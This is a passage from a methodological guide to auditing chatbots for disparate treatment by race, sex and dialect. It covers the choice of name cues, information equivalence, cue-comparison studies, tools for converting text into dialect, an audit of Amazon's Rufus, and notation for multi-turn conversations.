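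"Persona" can also mean a character that the assistant plays, as when a prompt says "You are a Black woman" instead of "The user is a Black woman." Researchers use this kind of role-play to see how well a model imitates a group's opinions, for example in a survey. It doesn't show how the assistant treats a member of that group, so a test for disparate treatment has to describe the user. Testers may also give a persona to a simulated user, a model that writes the user's side of the conversation.

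### What a name signals besides race or sex

Researchers often use names to signal race, but Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that those names might also signal education, income and citizenship. Tests that use some common name lists also partly compare religions, countries of origin and generations. One list includes Avrohom, Boruch and Yitzchok for White men, and Mamadou and Ibrahima for Black men. Another gives Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad for Black men. A third gives Black women the names Bessie, Hattie and Mamie, which suggest someone elderly.

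Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the condition that such a test breaks. An experiment has information equivalence if the text that changes people's belief about one attribute leaves their other relevant beliefs alone. Let Z be the version of the text, 1 or 0, and let B be everything a respondent believes about the background. Then for every respondent:

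B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

If this fails, the difference in responses need not be related to the effect of the attribute, even though the researcher assigned the versions at random.

To see how often it fails, they surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then ran placebo tests, asking about things the label should not change, such as the country's region, religion and wealth ten years earlier. With only the basic description, the two groups gave different answers on all ten features. People who read "democracy" thought the country was richer and more likely to be white, Christian and allied with the United States.

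Asking respondents to think of the country in the abstract didn't help. Adding details about trade and alliances narrowed the gaps on those features but left large gaps in religion, race and region. Extra details can also widen a gap. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting the story in the Middle East would strengthen the association between democracy and religion, because the two are more closely linked there than worldwide.

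The most effective version left the type of government to chance. An officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived or died, and the death led to a military coup. Respondents therefore had little reason to picture two different countries. Dafoe and colleagues found it difficult to imagine a similar story for race, because nothing assigns race at random while leaving a person's background the same.

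They also extended a study of welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker, respondents' guesses about her work experience and criminal convictions differed less between names. But their guesses about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed.

Only some of a name's extra associations spoil a test for disparate treatment. If a chatbot suggests a lower salary to Lakisha because it associates Black people with low pay, that is statistical discrimination, which employment law forbids. If it does so because the name suggests a poor family, whatever her race, the test has found an effect of class. To tell these apart, the tester needs Black- and White-sounding names with similar class associations. A gap between those names is much better evidence of an effect of race.

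### How to choose and pretest names

Researchers usually start with public records. Weeber and colleagues used voter registrations from North Carolina and kept a name for a group if at least 90% of people with that name belonged to the group. They chose five names for each group and held other attributes fixed, so that names for Black and White users, for instance, matched in sex and typical age. With so few names, one odd name makes up a fifth of the arm.

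Records show who has a name but not what people infer from it, so Bertrand and Mullainathan also surveyed people about the names they were considering and dropped Maurice and Jerome. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names* cautions against assuming that every name clearly signals where someone's family comes from. In a pretest for *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, 100 Americans guessed the race and sex suggested by each of 31 names. The researchers used 24 of the names, all of which had been matched to the intended race and sex by at least 80% of participants.

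A strict threshold tends to select unusual names, such as Xzavion or Jhett, and a model may react to a name's rarity as well as to what it signals. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) controlled for this in a study of surnames and social class in Chile, using ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones with no class label. For each surname, eight models divided 100 points between higher- and lower-status schools or universities. Seven gave the higher-status institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones, by 7 to 62 points. All eight gave those institutions more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity did not explain the association.

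Yet the surnames had little effect on how the models scored otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the gap between elite and common surnames was within a margin set in advance for treating scores as equal, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger gaps in scores (the correlation was 0.20, across only eight models). Testers can therefore use a placebo test to find out whether a chatbot associates the name Lakisha with poverty, but they need to compare the advice it gives to find out whether it treats her worse.

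Abdullah X also found that one model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored applications between 2.7 and 5.8 points lower when they included any surname. Weeber and colleagues found a similar effect in the Reddit disputes, where adding any cue about the user lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points. A tester who compares Lakisha's message with one that has no name may therefore mistake the effect of adding a name for an effect of race.

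### Four types of cue in 14.8 million prompts

The largest comparison of cues is by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the open-source OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone such as an employer was breaking the law. Models could reply only with a number or with "yes" or "no". The researchers produced 14,440 questions by varying the wording, jobs and cities in 501 questions that Kearney and others had compiled.

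They then added four types of cue for Black and White men and women in the United States:

- **Names.** They took 50 names for each combination of race and sex from each of three published lists, and put them in a memory note.
- **Explicit labels.** A memory note described the user in one of 23 ways, such as "a Black male".
- **Past conversations.** They took 50 sets of chats from each of two datasets, with one chat in each set for every combination of race and sex.
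- **Dialect.** They rewrote each question in African American English and used the original as the comparison.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue moved the average reply from the reply without a cue. They then checked whether two cues moved the replies to the same questions in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns matched perfectly.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
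|---|---|
| Same group, different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, different datasets of past conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, past conversations and other types of cue | about 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other types of cue | about 0.49 |
| Same group, average across different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

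The last two rows show that the type of cue affected the pattern of replies more than the user's race did. Replies to a Black user with a typical name were more like those to a White user with a typical name than those to a Black user writing in dialect.

A correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean Black and White users got equal treatment. If a model suggested $5,000 less to Black users on every question, the correlation would still be 1. Much of the correlation probably comes from text that both arms share, such as the words "User name is". The shared text may also explain why the three name lists give such similar results despite having few names in common.

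Weeber and colleagues report much better agreement between cues, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. However, they correlated the replies themselves, not the shifts from a baseline, so questions that get a "yes" whatever the cue raise the correlations. Their group comparisons were less consistent across cues. Past conversations by people led to significant differences in nine cases, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them.

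### When the direction of bias reverses

Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue in each of the nine combinations of three models and three tasks. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of men and women in eight of the nine combinations.

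For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, depending on the cue. With one cue, the model told Black users that the law was on their side about 4% less often than it told White users, and with another, about 2% more often. If White users got a "yes" 30% of the time, the gaps would be about one percentage point. OLMo 2's salary advice varied more, from 8% lower for Black users to 0.6% higher. Most of the reversals involve small gaps, but a tester who used only one cue could still confidently report the wrong direction.

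The researchers estimated how often this would happen by comparing each cue's conclusion with the one most cues supported. A single cue disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. Dialect and past conversations disagreed most often, and names rarely did. However, the majority may be wrong, and names were more likely to agree with it because they supplied three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison.

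One reason for the disagreement is that models do not identify the group equally well from every cue. The researchers gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black or White, with "Unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often they guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
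| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past conversations, depending on the dataset | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

If a name test finds no difference, the model may treat the groups equally, or the names may have been too weak a signal. A model can also respond to a cue without naming the group. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced the model's largest gaps between Black and White users. Tonneau and colleagues warn that a model's guess about race is not direct evidence of its internal processing.

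Cues also differ in what they add to a prompt besides identity. A question without a cue averaged 42 words, while one that followed a past conversation averaged 182 or 288, depending on the dataset. The reading level of the text helped to predict the replies in all nine combinations of model and task. The model's guess about the user's race helped to predict them in seven, usually with a stronger association than the race the cue was meant to signal. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, but only $238 more when the cue was meant to signal a Black user rather than a White one. The guesses were not randomly assigned, so these figures show an association and not necessarily a cause.

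Two cues can give different results without either being wrong, because the tests may be measuring different effects. A name or label changes only a few words, so its result is closer to the all-else-equal effect. Past conversations and dialect also bring in topics, tone and phrasing that vary with race in real life, so their results are closer to the within-group effect. But 50 chats are a small sample of how a whole group writes. In one of the two datasets, the researchers did not match the chats by topic, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap there.

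### Questions whose right answer depends on the attribute

Many tests count any difference as unfair. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) call a model fair if its output doesn't change when only the protected attribute differs. That works for a question about overtime pay, but not for every medical question. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are signs of a heart attack for many women. A chatbot that tells both Emily and Greg to rest when they report these symptoms would pass the test, even though the advice is dangerous for Emily.

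The simplest solution is to leave such questions out. Tonneau and colleagues used only medical questions for which the right advice did not depend on the user's race or sex. Any difference between the answers was then hard to justify, but the test could not detect failures like the one above. To detect them, the tester can write down the right answer for each arm and compare how often the chatbot gets it wrong in each. Since a first name is weak evidence of someone's sex, the right answer in an unclear case may be to ask the user's sex, or to explain how the symptoms differ between men and women.

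### Identities that nobody would volunteer

Some stated identities are clear but unnatural. Weeber and colleagues' templates include "As a White individual:" and "I identify as 27 years old", followed directly by an unrelated question. Few people introduce a salary question that way. A reader would wonder why the user had mentioned their identity, and a model may also treat it as relevant. When older users stated their age, for instance, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher, perhaps because age suggests experience.

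The comparison between arms is still fair, since both users state an identity, but it applies only to people who write like that, who may be rare. The tester can make the statement more natural by giving the user a reason for it, such as "I'm 58 and worried that I'll be the oldest applicant". This adds a worry, so the younger user needs a similar one. Otherwise, a stored profile is a better place for the information, if the product has one.

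Explicit labels are still a useful check, because all three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested identified Black users far more often from labels than from any other cue. But the differences that labels produce are not an upper limit on bias, since dialect sometimes produced larger ones.

### Generated pairs that change a second fact

Testers who need thousands of pairs usually generate them with software, which may change more than the protected attribute. In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) define a "counterfactual" pair as two sentences that are identical apart from a protected attribute, and they expect the model to respond to both in the same tone. But their example changes both the nurse's gender and whether the nurse is recognized. A young male nurse "is recognized" for exceptional patient care, while a young female nurse "is not recognized" for it.

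In one example, a male nurse receives recognition and a female nurse does not. A model that congratulates him and sympathises with her responds appropriately to both, but the test would count its response as unfair. The pair would test for bias only if both nurses received recognition or neither did. Another example changes a woman to a man, but also changes a beginner to a senior engineer and "severe financial hardship" to "financial hardship". Those two people should get different career advice whatever their sex.

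*GenFair* reports faults in 73% of its pairs for GPT-4.0, compared with 54% for pairs from simple templates, and presents the higher figure as better detection. But a method that changes other facts along with identity will also find more differences. If many of the generated pairs resemble these examples, the 73% figure is a poor measure of bias.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, took more precautions when they added attributes to existing test questions. Their rules allowed only minimal edits and no contradictions, so "female employee" could become "older female employee" but not "child female employee". GPT-5.2 checked every pair, then two experts reviewed a random tenth of those that remained and approved 93.5%. At that rate, about 31,000 of the 479,066 pairs would still have a flaw, such as a change of meaning or unnatural phrasing, which is a serious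 problem for a test meant to detect gaps of one or two percent.

### A procedure for using several cues

1. **Start from the product.** List the ways in which it could learn the attribute, such as a sign-up form, a memory or the user's own words. Choose at least two types of cue from that list, and add an explicit label as a check.
2. **Build large sets of names.** Use several dozen per arm, with similar ages, class associations and rarity. Remove names that signal a religion or nationality unless that is the attribute under test. Have people guess what each name signals before using it.
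3. **Run placebo tests on the model.** In separate chats, ask it to guess the user's race, age, income, religion and country from each cue. If the arms differ on something besides the attribute, change the names or add a detail to both messages, then test again.
4. **Include an arm without any cue.** This shows what adding a cue does by itself. Measure disparate treatment between the arms that have cues.
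5. **Sort the questions.** Mark those where the attribute should affect the answer, and write down the right answer for each arm.
6. **Check every pair for other changes.** Software can list all the words that differ between the two texts. A person should read a sample, and all the pairs that produced the largest differences.
7. **Record the conditions.** Parziale and colleagues suggest recording the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the threshold for a pass. Set the threshold before collecting replies.
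8. **Report each cue separately.** Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues instead of a single pooled figure. For each cue, give the difference between arms, its confidence interval and how often the model identified the group. If a chatbot suggests $2,000 less to Black users when the cue is a name and $2,000 more when it is a past conversation, an average of zero would hide both results.

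## Changing the user's dialect

Dialect affects everything the user writes, while a name may appear only once in a conversation. A tester can change Emily to Lakisha without altering the request, but changing "My landlord hasn't fixed the heating" to "My landlord ain't fixed the heating" rewords it, so the tester has to check that both versions mean the same thing. The chatbot may also understand one version better than the other.

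A dialect has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Pronunciation can show in writing too, as when someone types "talmbout" for "talking about". Most research on chatbots and dialect concerns African American English, whose speakers are mainly, though not only, Black Americans. It follows consistent rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the examples "she fun", which leaves out "is", and "he be walking to school", which describes something he does regularly. Tests usually compare African American English with standard American English, the variety people use in offices and classrooms.

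### Matched guise probing

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have used the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Without mentioning race, they put a tweet into the prompt "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" or another adjective. Then they did the same with a standard English tweet. In one pair, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real".

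One set of texts had 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. The other was a sample of 2,000 tweets that were not translations of one another. The translated pairs come closer to measuring the all-else-equal effect. The unpaired tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, so they come closer to measuring the within-group effect.

The 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, associated the dialect with strongly negative words. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, its top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard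 English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in dialect and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

These models are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same translated pairs to test three later models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, asking them to rate 12 traits from 1 to 5. The models still rated tweets in dialect as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gaps grew when a model saw both versions side by side. A chatbot normally sees one user's messages at a time, so the ratings of single tweets are the better guide to how it might treat that user.

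### Formality and profanity in the paired tweets

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports that the translated pairs differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the translations for a dataset published in 2020. Their instructions described standard English as the language of professional communication and told them to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and delete emoticons. The workers had to keep all swear words except the n-word, but they often removed others. In more than 10% of pairs, the original has more swear words than the translation. Some workers also expanded contractions, such as "don't" to "do not".

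A model that reacts badly to swearing or sloppy punctuation from anyone would therefore look prejudiced against the dialect. Harvey and colleagues suggest using tweets that other users wrote in standard English, since these are likely to be about as informal. The unpaired tweets already come close to that comparison. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), gives the results for each set:

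| Decision and set of tweets | African American English | Standard English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction, translated pairs | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 |
| Conviction, unpaired tweets | 70.9% | 68.2% | 2.7 |
| Death sentence, translated pairs | 27.3% | 24.3% | 3.0 |
| Death sentence, unpaired tweets | 28.4% | 19.9% | 8.5 |

The gap in convictions is much smaller with unpaired tweets, but the gap in death sentences is larger. So the crowdworkers' editing can't explain the whole result, although differences in topic may explain part of the gap between unpaired tweets.

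Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately in short phrases, such as "she be drinking" against "she's usually drinking". These phrases leave little room for differences in swearing or punctuation. All eight features evoked stereotypes. The effect was strongest for "be" and weakest for a missing "-s", as in "she sing". The experiment covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The objection to the pairs applies fully to the later ratings by Kondapally and colleagues. It also applies fully to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, which tested housing decisions with 260 pairs from the same dataset.

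### Race, proxy or unequal function

A chatbot might give worse answers to dialect users because it infers that they are Black, because it links the dialect itself with bad qualities, or because it doesn't understand them. In the first two cases, the test has found something close to disparate treatment. A failure to understand is closer to disparate impact. The three explanations predict different results:

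| Explanation | What a tester should find |
|---|---|
| The chatbot infers race and treats Black users worse | A similar gap when a name or label signals race, and a smaller gap when a user writes in the dialect but says she is white |
| The chatbot uses the dialect as a proxy for the kind of person who speaks it | Worse treatment even when it understands the message, and worse than for dialects equally far from standard English |
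| The chatbot works less well on the dialect | Errors on particular constructions, in whichever dialect they occur, and similar errors on other text that is hard to read |

To test whether misunderstanding could explain their results, Hofmann and colleagues corrupted standard English tweets, giving each word a 25% chance of a random change, such as a wrong letter or an extra word. This text was much harder for the models to predict than African American English, but it evoked stereotypes about half as strong (0.048 against 0.097 on their scale, where 0 means no association). In a separate set of stories, African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006. An invented error, "he am going", evoked no stereotype. These results point to prejudice against African American English in particular, at least in the three older models they tested.

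Those models may not have been reacting to race as such. Most of the models in the main study described African Americans favourably when the prompt named them, and unfavourably when it contained only the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found that a label widened the gap, but their label named the dialect rather than the race. Section 3's comparison of cues supports the same interpretation, since dialect produced large gaps even in a model that never guessed from it that a user was Black.

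There is also good evidence that models work less well in some dialects. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, converted multiple-choice questions into six dialects and gave them to three models. Such questions have one right answer and reveal little about the person asking, so prejudice has less opportunity to affect the results. Three grammatical features caused much of the loss in accuracy: leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, using "y'all", and using "it's" for "there is", as in "It's some food in the fridge". On questions where one of these features applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss, and for 64% to 85% in American dialects.

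The size of the loss depends on which questions the researchers count. For African American English, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 1.9 points on a full set of yes-or-no questions, and by 5.0 points on those it had answered correctly in standard English. The larger figure leaves out every question that the model got wrong in standard English and right in dialect. Any rewording will flip some answers in both directions, so the smaller figure better measures how much worse the model serves dialect users.

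A tester can also check whether the chatbot misunderstood the dialect by asking it, in a new chat, to restate each message in standard English. If the restatement is correct but the advice is still worse, misunderstanding is a less likely cause. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and others in which significant performance gaps remained when models were asked to translate questions into standard English first.

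### Text from native speakers

The best dialect text comes from people who speak the dialect and write messages for the chatbot's task. Harvey and colleagues call this the gold standard but note that recruiting and paying enough speakers may be too expensive, especially for testers outside the company. Lin and others paid speakers of African American English to rewrite a modest set of about 1,200 reasoning problems.

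Rewriting a question in dialect is still different from writing one in dialect from the start. The rewriter may keep the structure of the standard English question, or may use more dialect than usual because they were asked for it. Existing text avoids these problems but has its own biases. Tweets and song lyrics are often performances, and interviews record speech, but people don't type exactly as they speak.

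A tester who can hire only a few native speakers should have them write some of the messages from scratch. Comparing the results from these messages with those from converted text then shows how far the conversion can be trusted.

### Rule-based conversion with Multi-VALUE

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, built the best-known tool for converting standard English into other varieties. It uses the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and how common each is in each variety. Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of them and covers 50 dialects. It analyses the grammar of a sentence, finds the places where a rule could apply, and draws at random to decide whether to apply it:

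| How common the feature is in the dialect | Chance of applying the rule |
|---|---|
| Obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor rare | 60% |
| Rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

For example, leaving out "is" turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying". Applying all the rules for African American English produces "She always be studying".

A rule changes a sentence only if the sentence has the right construction and the draw selects the rule. If a sentence could take three rare features, each with a 30% chance of being applied, the chance that none is applied is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The tool therefore leaves many sentences unchanged when a dialect has few recorded features. When Ziems and colleagues converted 7,983 questions, the tool changed 85.4% of them for Indian English but only 21.6% for Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans.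 Suppose that a chatbot's accuracy falls by 10 points on the questions that change. If only 21.6% of them change, the average fall across all questions is about 2 points. That average is a fair estimate if Chicano users really write that way, but it hides a serious problem with the sentences that do differ, so testers should report both the average fall and the fall on the changed questions.

Too many changes are also a problem, because errors accumulate even if each rule is reliable. If each change is right 95% of the time, a question with four changes is entirely right only 81% of the time. Native speakers accepted 82.7% of the questions changed into Chicano English but only 66.1% of those changed into Indian English, which had more changes each. The researchers checked the rules with 72 native speakers of ten varieties, but only one of the speakers used urban African American English.

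The database may be out of date. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native linguists to rate its features again for nine national varieties of English. Their ratings of what users would write matched the database for only 34% of features, and they found many of the converted texts exaggerated or old-fashioned. One method that relied on the database gave an Irish user the word "thou", which the Irish annotators called archaic. It also kept "linen closet", while *DialectLLM*'s own version used the Irish term "hot press". Multi-VALUE likewise changes grammar but leaves most vocabulary alone.

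Converted text can therefore make a dialect look harder or easier for models than it is. In tests by Ziems and colleagues, converted Indian English reduced accuracy slightly more than text that native speakers had corrected. For African American English, De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study by Lin and others in which rule-based text hurt performance considerably less than text by human speakers. Harvey and colleagues also warn that converted text can show bias against text in African American English, but that showing bias against Black Americans requires text written by Black Americans.

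### Translation by a language model

Language models can change vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar, and can convert thousands of messages cheaply. But they tend to exaggerate a dialect when a prompt asks them to imitate it, and to return to standard grammar when it doesn't. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models to continue real conversations in African American English, and all of them used less of the dialect than the human speakers.

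Oh and colleagues dealt with the drift towards standard grammar by having the model apply grammatical rules one at a time and having linguists review the results. The review exposed faults in the instructions. One example, generated by a model in earlier work, changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". It was meant to show a change of tense, but models learned from it to delete any mention of time. In a test of a travel chatbot, "My flight left on Monday" could lose "on Monday" in only one of the two versions being compared.

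Translating in the opposite direction avoids asking a model to invent the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started with 17,495 real tweets, translated them into standard English and then translated the results back. Three native speakers judged whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples, and all three gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time. That figure measures agreement between the reviewers, not the share of correct translations.

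The back-translation helps to separate bias in the tested model from errors by the translator. Let y₁ be the label (positive, negative or neutral) that the tested model gives the original tweet, y₂ its label for the standard English version, and y₃ its label for the back-translation. The researchers calculate:

Consistency = P(y₁ = y₂ | y₁ = y₃)

If the model labels the original tweet "positive" and its back-translation "negative", the translator may have changed the meaning, so the formula excludes that tweet. The researchers also excluded tweets unless native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, consistency was 0.866, so the label changed with the dialect in about 13% of the remaining tweets. Back-translation doesn't catch every error, because a translator can lose some of the tone in standard English and happen to restore it when translating back.

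The housing test in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* used model-generated text for two Nigerian varieties. Two native speakers checked the text for meaning and authenticity, but the paper acknowledges that the features in such text still reflect what the model has learned about a variety. Reviewers are more likely to catch an unnatural phrase than to notice that every speaker sounds the same.

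### The audit of Amazon Rufus

Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They took 30 questions that Amazon had suggested to customers or reported receiving from them, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" They used Multi-VALUE to convert each question into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard English original. They made four versions of each of these six: as written, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and in lower case without punctuation but with typos. This gave 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts.

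They typed the prompts into Amazon's mobile app from a new account and cleared the history each time. Rufus consistently gave the same answer to a repeated prompt, so they sent each one only once. They marked each reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it stated something false or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product page.

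They compared the varieties with paired t-tests, which look at the difference between two versions of the same question, and corrected for the number of comparisons:

| Compared with standard English | Significant result |
|---|---|
| African American English | More incorrect replies (p < 0.01) |
| Indian English | More incorrect and more unsure replies (p < 0.01) |
| Singaporean English | More incorrect and more unsure replies (p < 0.01) |
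| Singaporean English with typos, against standard English with typos | More incorrect replies (p < 0.05) |

The researchers reported no significant difference for Appalachian or Chicano English. They discarded and regenerated some Appalachian prompts that had changed too much. Many of the Chicano prompts were identical to the originals, so the Chicano result is weak evidence that Rufus serves Chicano users equally well.

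A missing form of "to be" caused most of the failures on product questions. Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6%) when the verb was present, but failed 25 times out of 36 (69%) when it was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Instead of answering, it searched for other products, perhaps because a question without "is" looks much like something a customer would type into a search box.

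This is strong evidence of unequal function. The missing verb is a feature of both African American and Singaporean English, and prejudice against Black users wouldn't explain why Singaporean English had the same problem. The 69% figure is less certain because the 144 product prompts are six questions in 24 versions each, so they're far from independent. The converter also sometimes made other changes, such as turning "this jacket" into "this here jacket". Sending the same questions with only the verb removed would show how much the missing verb matters.

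The researchers also tried an automated test. They gave GPT-4o mini instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, then sent this copy 1,620 prompts. In more than 90% of cases, the copy matched the real Rufus on whether it expressed uncertainty. But if both rarely express uncertainty, they will often match by chance. The copy also had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so it couldn't have revealed the failure with the missing verb.

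### Checking that both versions mean the same

A conversion can be grammatical in both dialects and still change the facts. The risk is greatest with aspect markers, words that show how an action unfolds over time. De Timmerman and colleagues, drawing on linguist Lisa Green's 2002 introduction to African American English, define habitual "be" as marking a repeated or habitual action. A user who writes "My chest be hurting" has a pain that keeps coming back, while one who writes "My chest is hurting" has it now. A chatbot that tells the first user to see a doctor this week and the second to call an ambulance may have understood both messages correctly.

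A closer pair would be "My chest be hurting" and "My chest keeps hurting". In their phrase-by-phrase test, Hofmann and colleagues added "usually" to the standard version for the same reason. Other words in the sentence can also supply the habitual meaning, as "always" does in both "She always be studying" and "She is always studying".

The marker "done" shows that an action is complete, as in "she done finished", an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. "I done sent the form" is close to "I've already sent the form". If a converter produced "I'm sending the form" instead, the two users would need different advice about a deadline. Double negatives also need care, because someone unfamiliar with the dialect might think they cancel out. "I ain't got no insurance" means that the user has none. In the tests by Ziems and colleagues, double negatives sometimes changed a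 model's answer from yes to no.

Asking reviewers whether two sentences "mean the same" may miss such differences, because people often say yes to a near match. A safer method is to show each message separately to speakers of its dialect and ask them factual questions about it, such as whether the chest hurts now and how often. If the answers differ between the arms, the tester should rewrite the pair before sending it to a chatbot.

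### Dialect over several turns

In a conversation, the tester also has to decide how much dialect to put in each message. De Timmerman and colleagues counted five grammatical features in 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English. They chose interviews in which the interviewer was also African American and knew the speaker well, since people may use more standard English with strangers. Even so, 37 of the excerpts contained none of the five features, and only 22 contained more than one. Habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns.

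These figures leave out vocabulary, pronunciation and other grammar, and they include the interviewers' turns. But they suggest that a user with several dialect features in every message would be unusual. Hofmann and colleagues found that, in sentences of 10 to 15 words, those with at least three features evoked stereotypes more than twice as strong as those with one (0.069 against 0.029). Because the number of features affects the result, a tester can run one version with few features and another with many, and report the results separately.

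A user's dialect should also be consistent from one message to the next. If a tester converts each message separately with Multi-VALUE, the tool randomly selects features again for each one. A feature with a 60% chance of being selected would appear in all five of five suitable messages only about 8% of the time. Oh and colleagues randomly select the rules once for a whole conversation, so each feature is available throughout or not at all. Real speakers probably fall in between. They leave out "is" only some of the time, but they're unlikely to write "y'all" in one message and "youse" in the next.

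Speakers also adjust to their listener. Ziems and colleagues compare a dialect to a set of switches that people turn on and off, or use more or less often, depending on the situation. Some users may write to a chatbot as they would to a friend, and others as they would to an office. Harvey and colleagues leave it to future work to test how closely converted prompts match what dialect speakers write to chatbots. Until there is better evidence, a tester can include one user who keeps the dialect throughout and another who starts in dialect and moves towards standard English.

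If the user switches from dialect to standard English on a schedule, both arms can have the same number of messages with the same content. If the user switches only after the chatbot misunderstands, the switch is a response to the treatment. A test that forced that user to stay in dialect, or rewrote the earlier messages in standard English, would measure something different.

The tester should convert only the user's messages and give the chatbot no instructions about style. A reply in standard English isn't worse treatment in itself. De Timmerman and colleagues cite one study in which telling a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping, and another in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower the more the chatbots used the dialect. It is different if a user asks for help with a speech or a story and the chatbot removes the dialect without being asked,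 because that changes the user's own voice.

Dialect in a single message can affect a model's answers in later turns. Ziems and colleagues tested models on conversations in which each question could depend on earlier ones. When the dialect led a model to answer one question wrongly, the model sometimes also failed later questions that the conversion to dialect had left unchanged.

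## How one change spreads through later turns

Eloundou and colleagues note in a footnote that nobody can replay an entire chat under another name. If the chatbot's first reply to Greg differs from its reply to Emily, her second message may not make sense in his chat.

Testing only the first message avoids the problem of diverging conversations but misses the later turns. A user who gets a vague answer may ask again and end up with the same help as everyone else, or may give up. To find out which happens, the tester has to let the two conversations diverge and then decide which differences to count as effects of the name.

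### A formal model of a conversation

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), whose simulated users adapt to each reply, supplies a convenient notation. The user's message in exchange t is uₜ and the chatbot's reply is vₜ. The history after t exchanges is:

Hₜ = ((u₁, v₁), …, (uₜ, vₜ))

Two rules produce the next exchange. The user policy, π, decides what the user says next, given the history. The chatbot, p, answers on the basis of the cue c (such as a name in its memory), the history and the new message. The sign ~ means "comes at random from":

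uₜ₊₁ ~ π(Hₜ)

vₜ₊₁ ~ p(c, Hₜ, uₜ₊₁)

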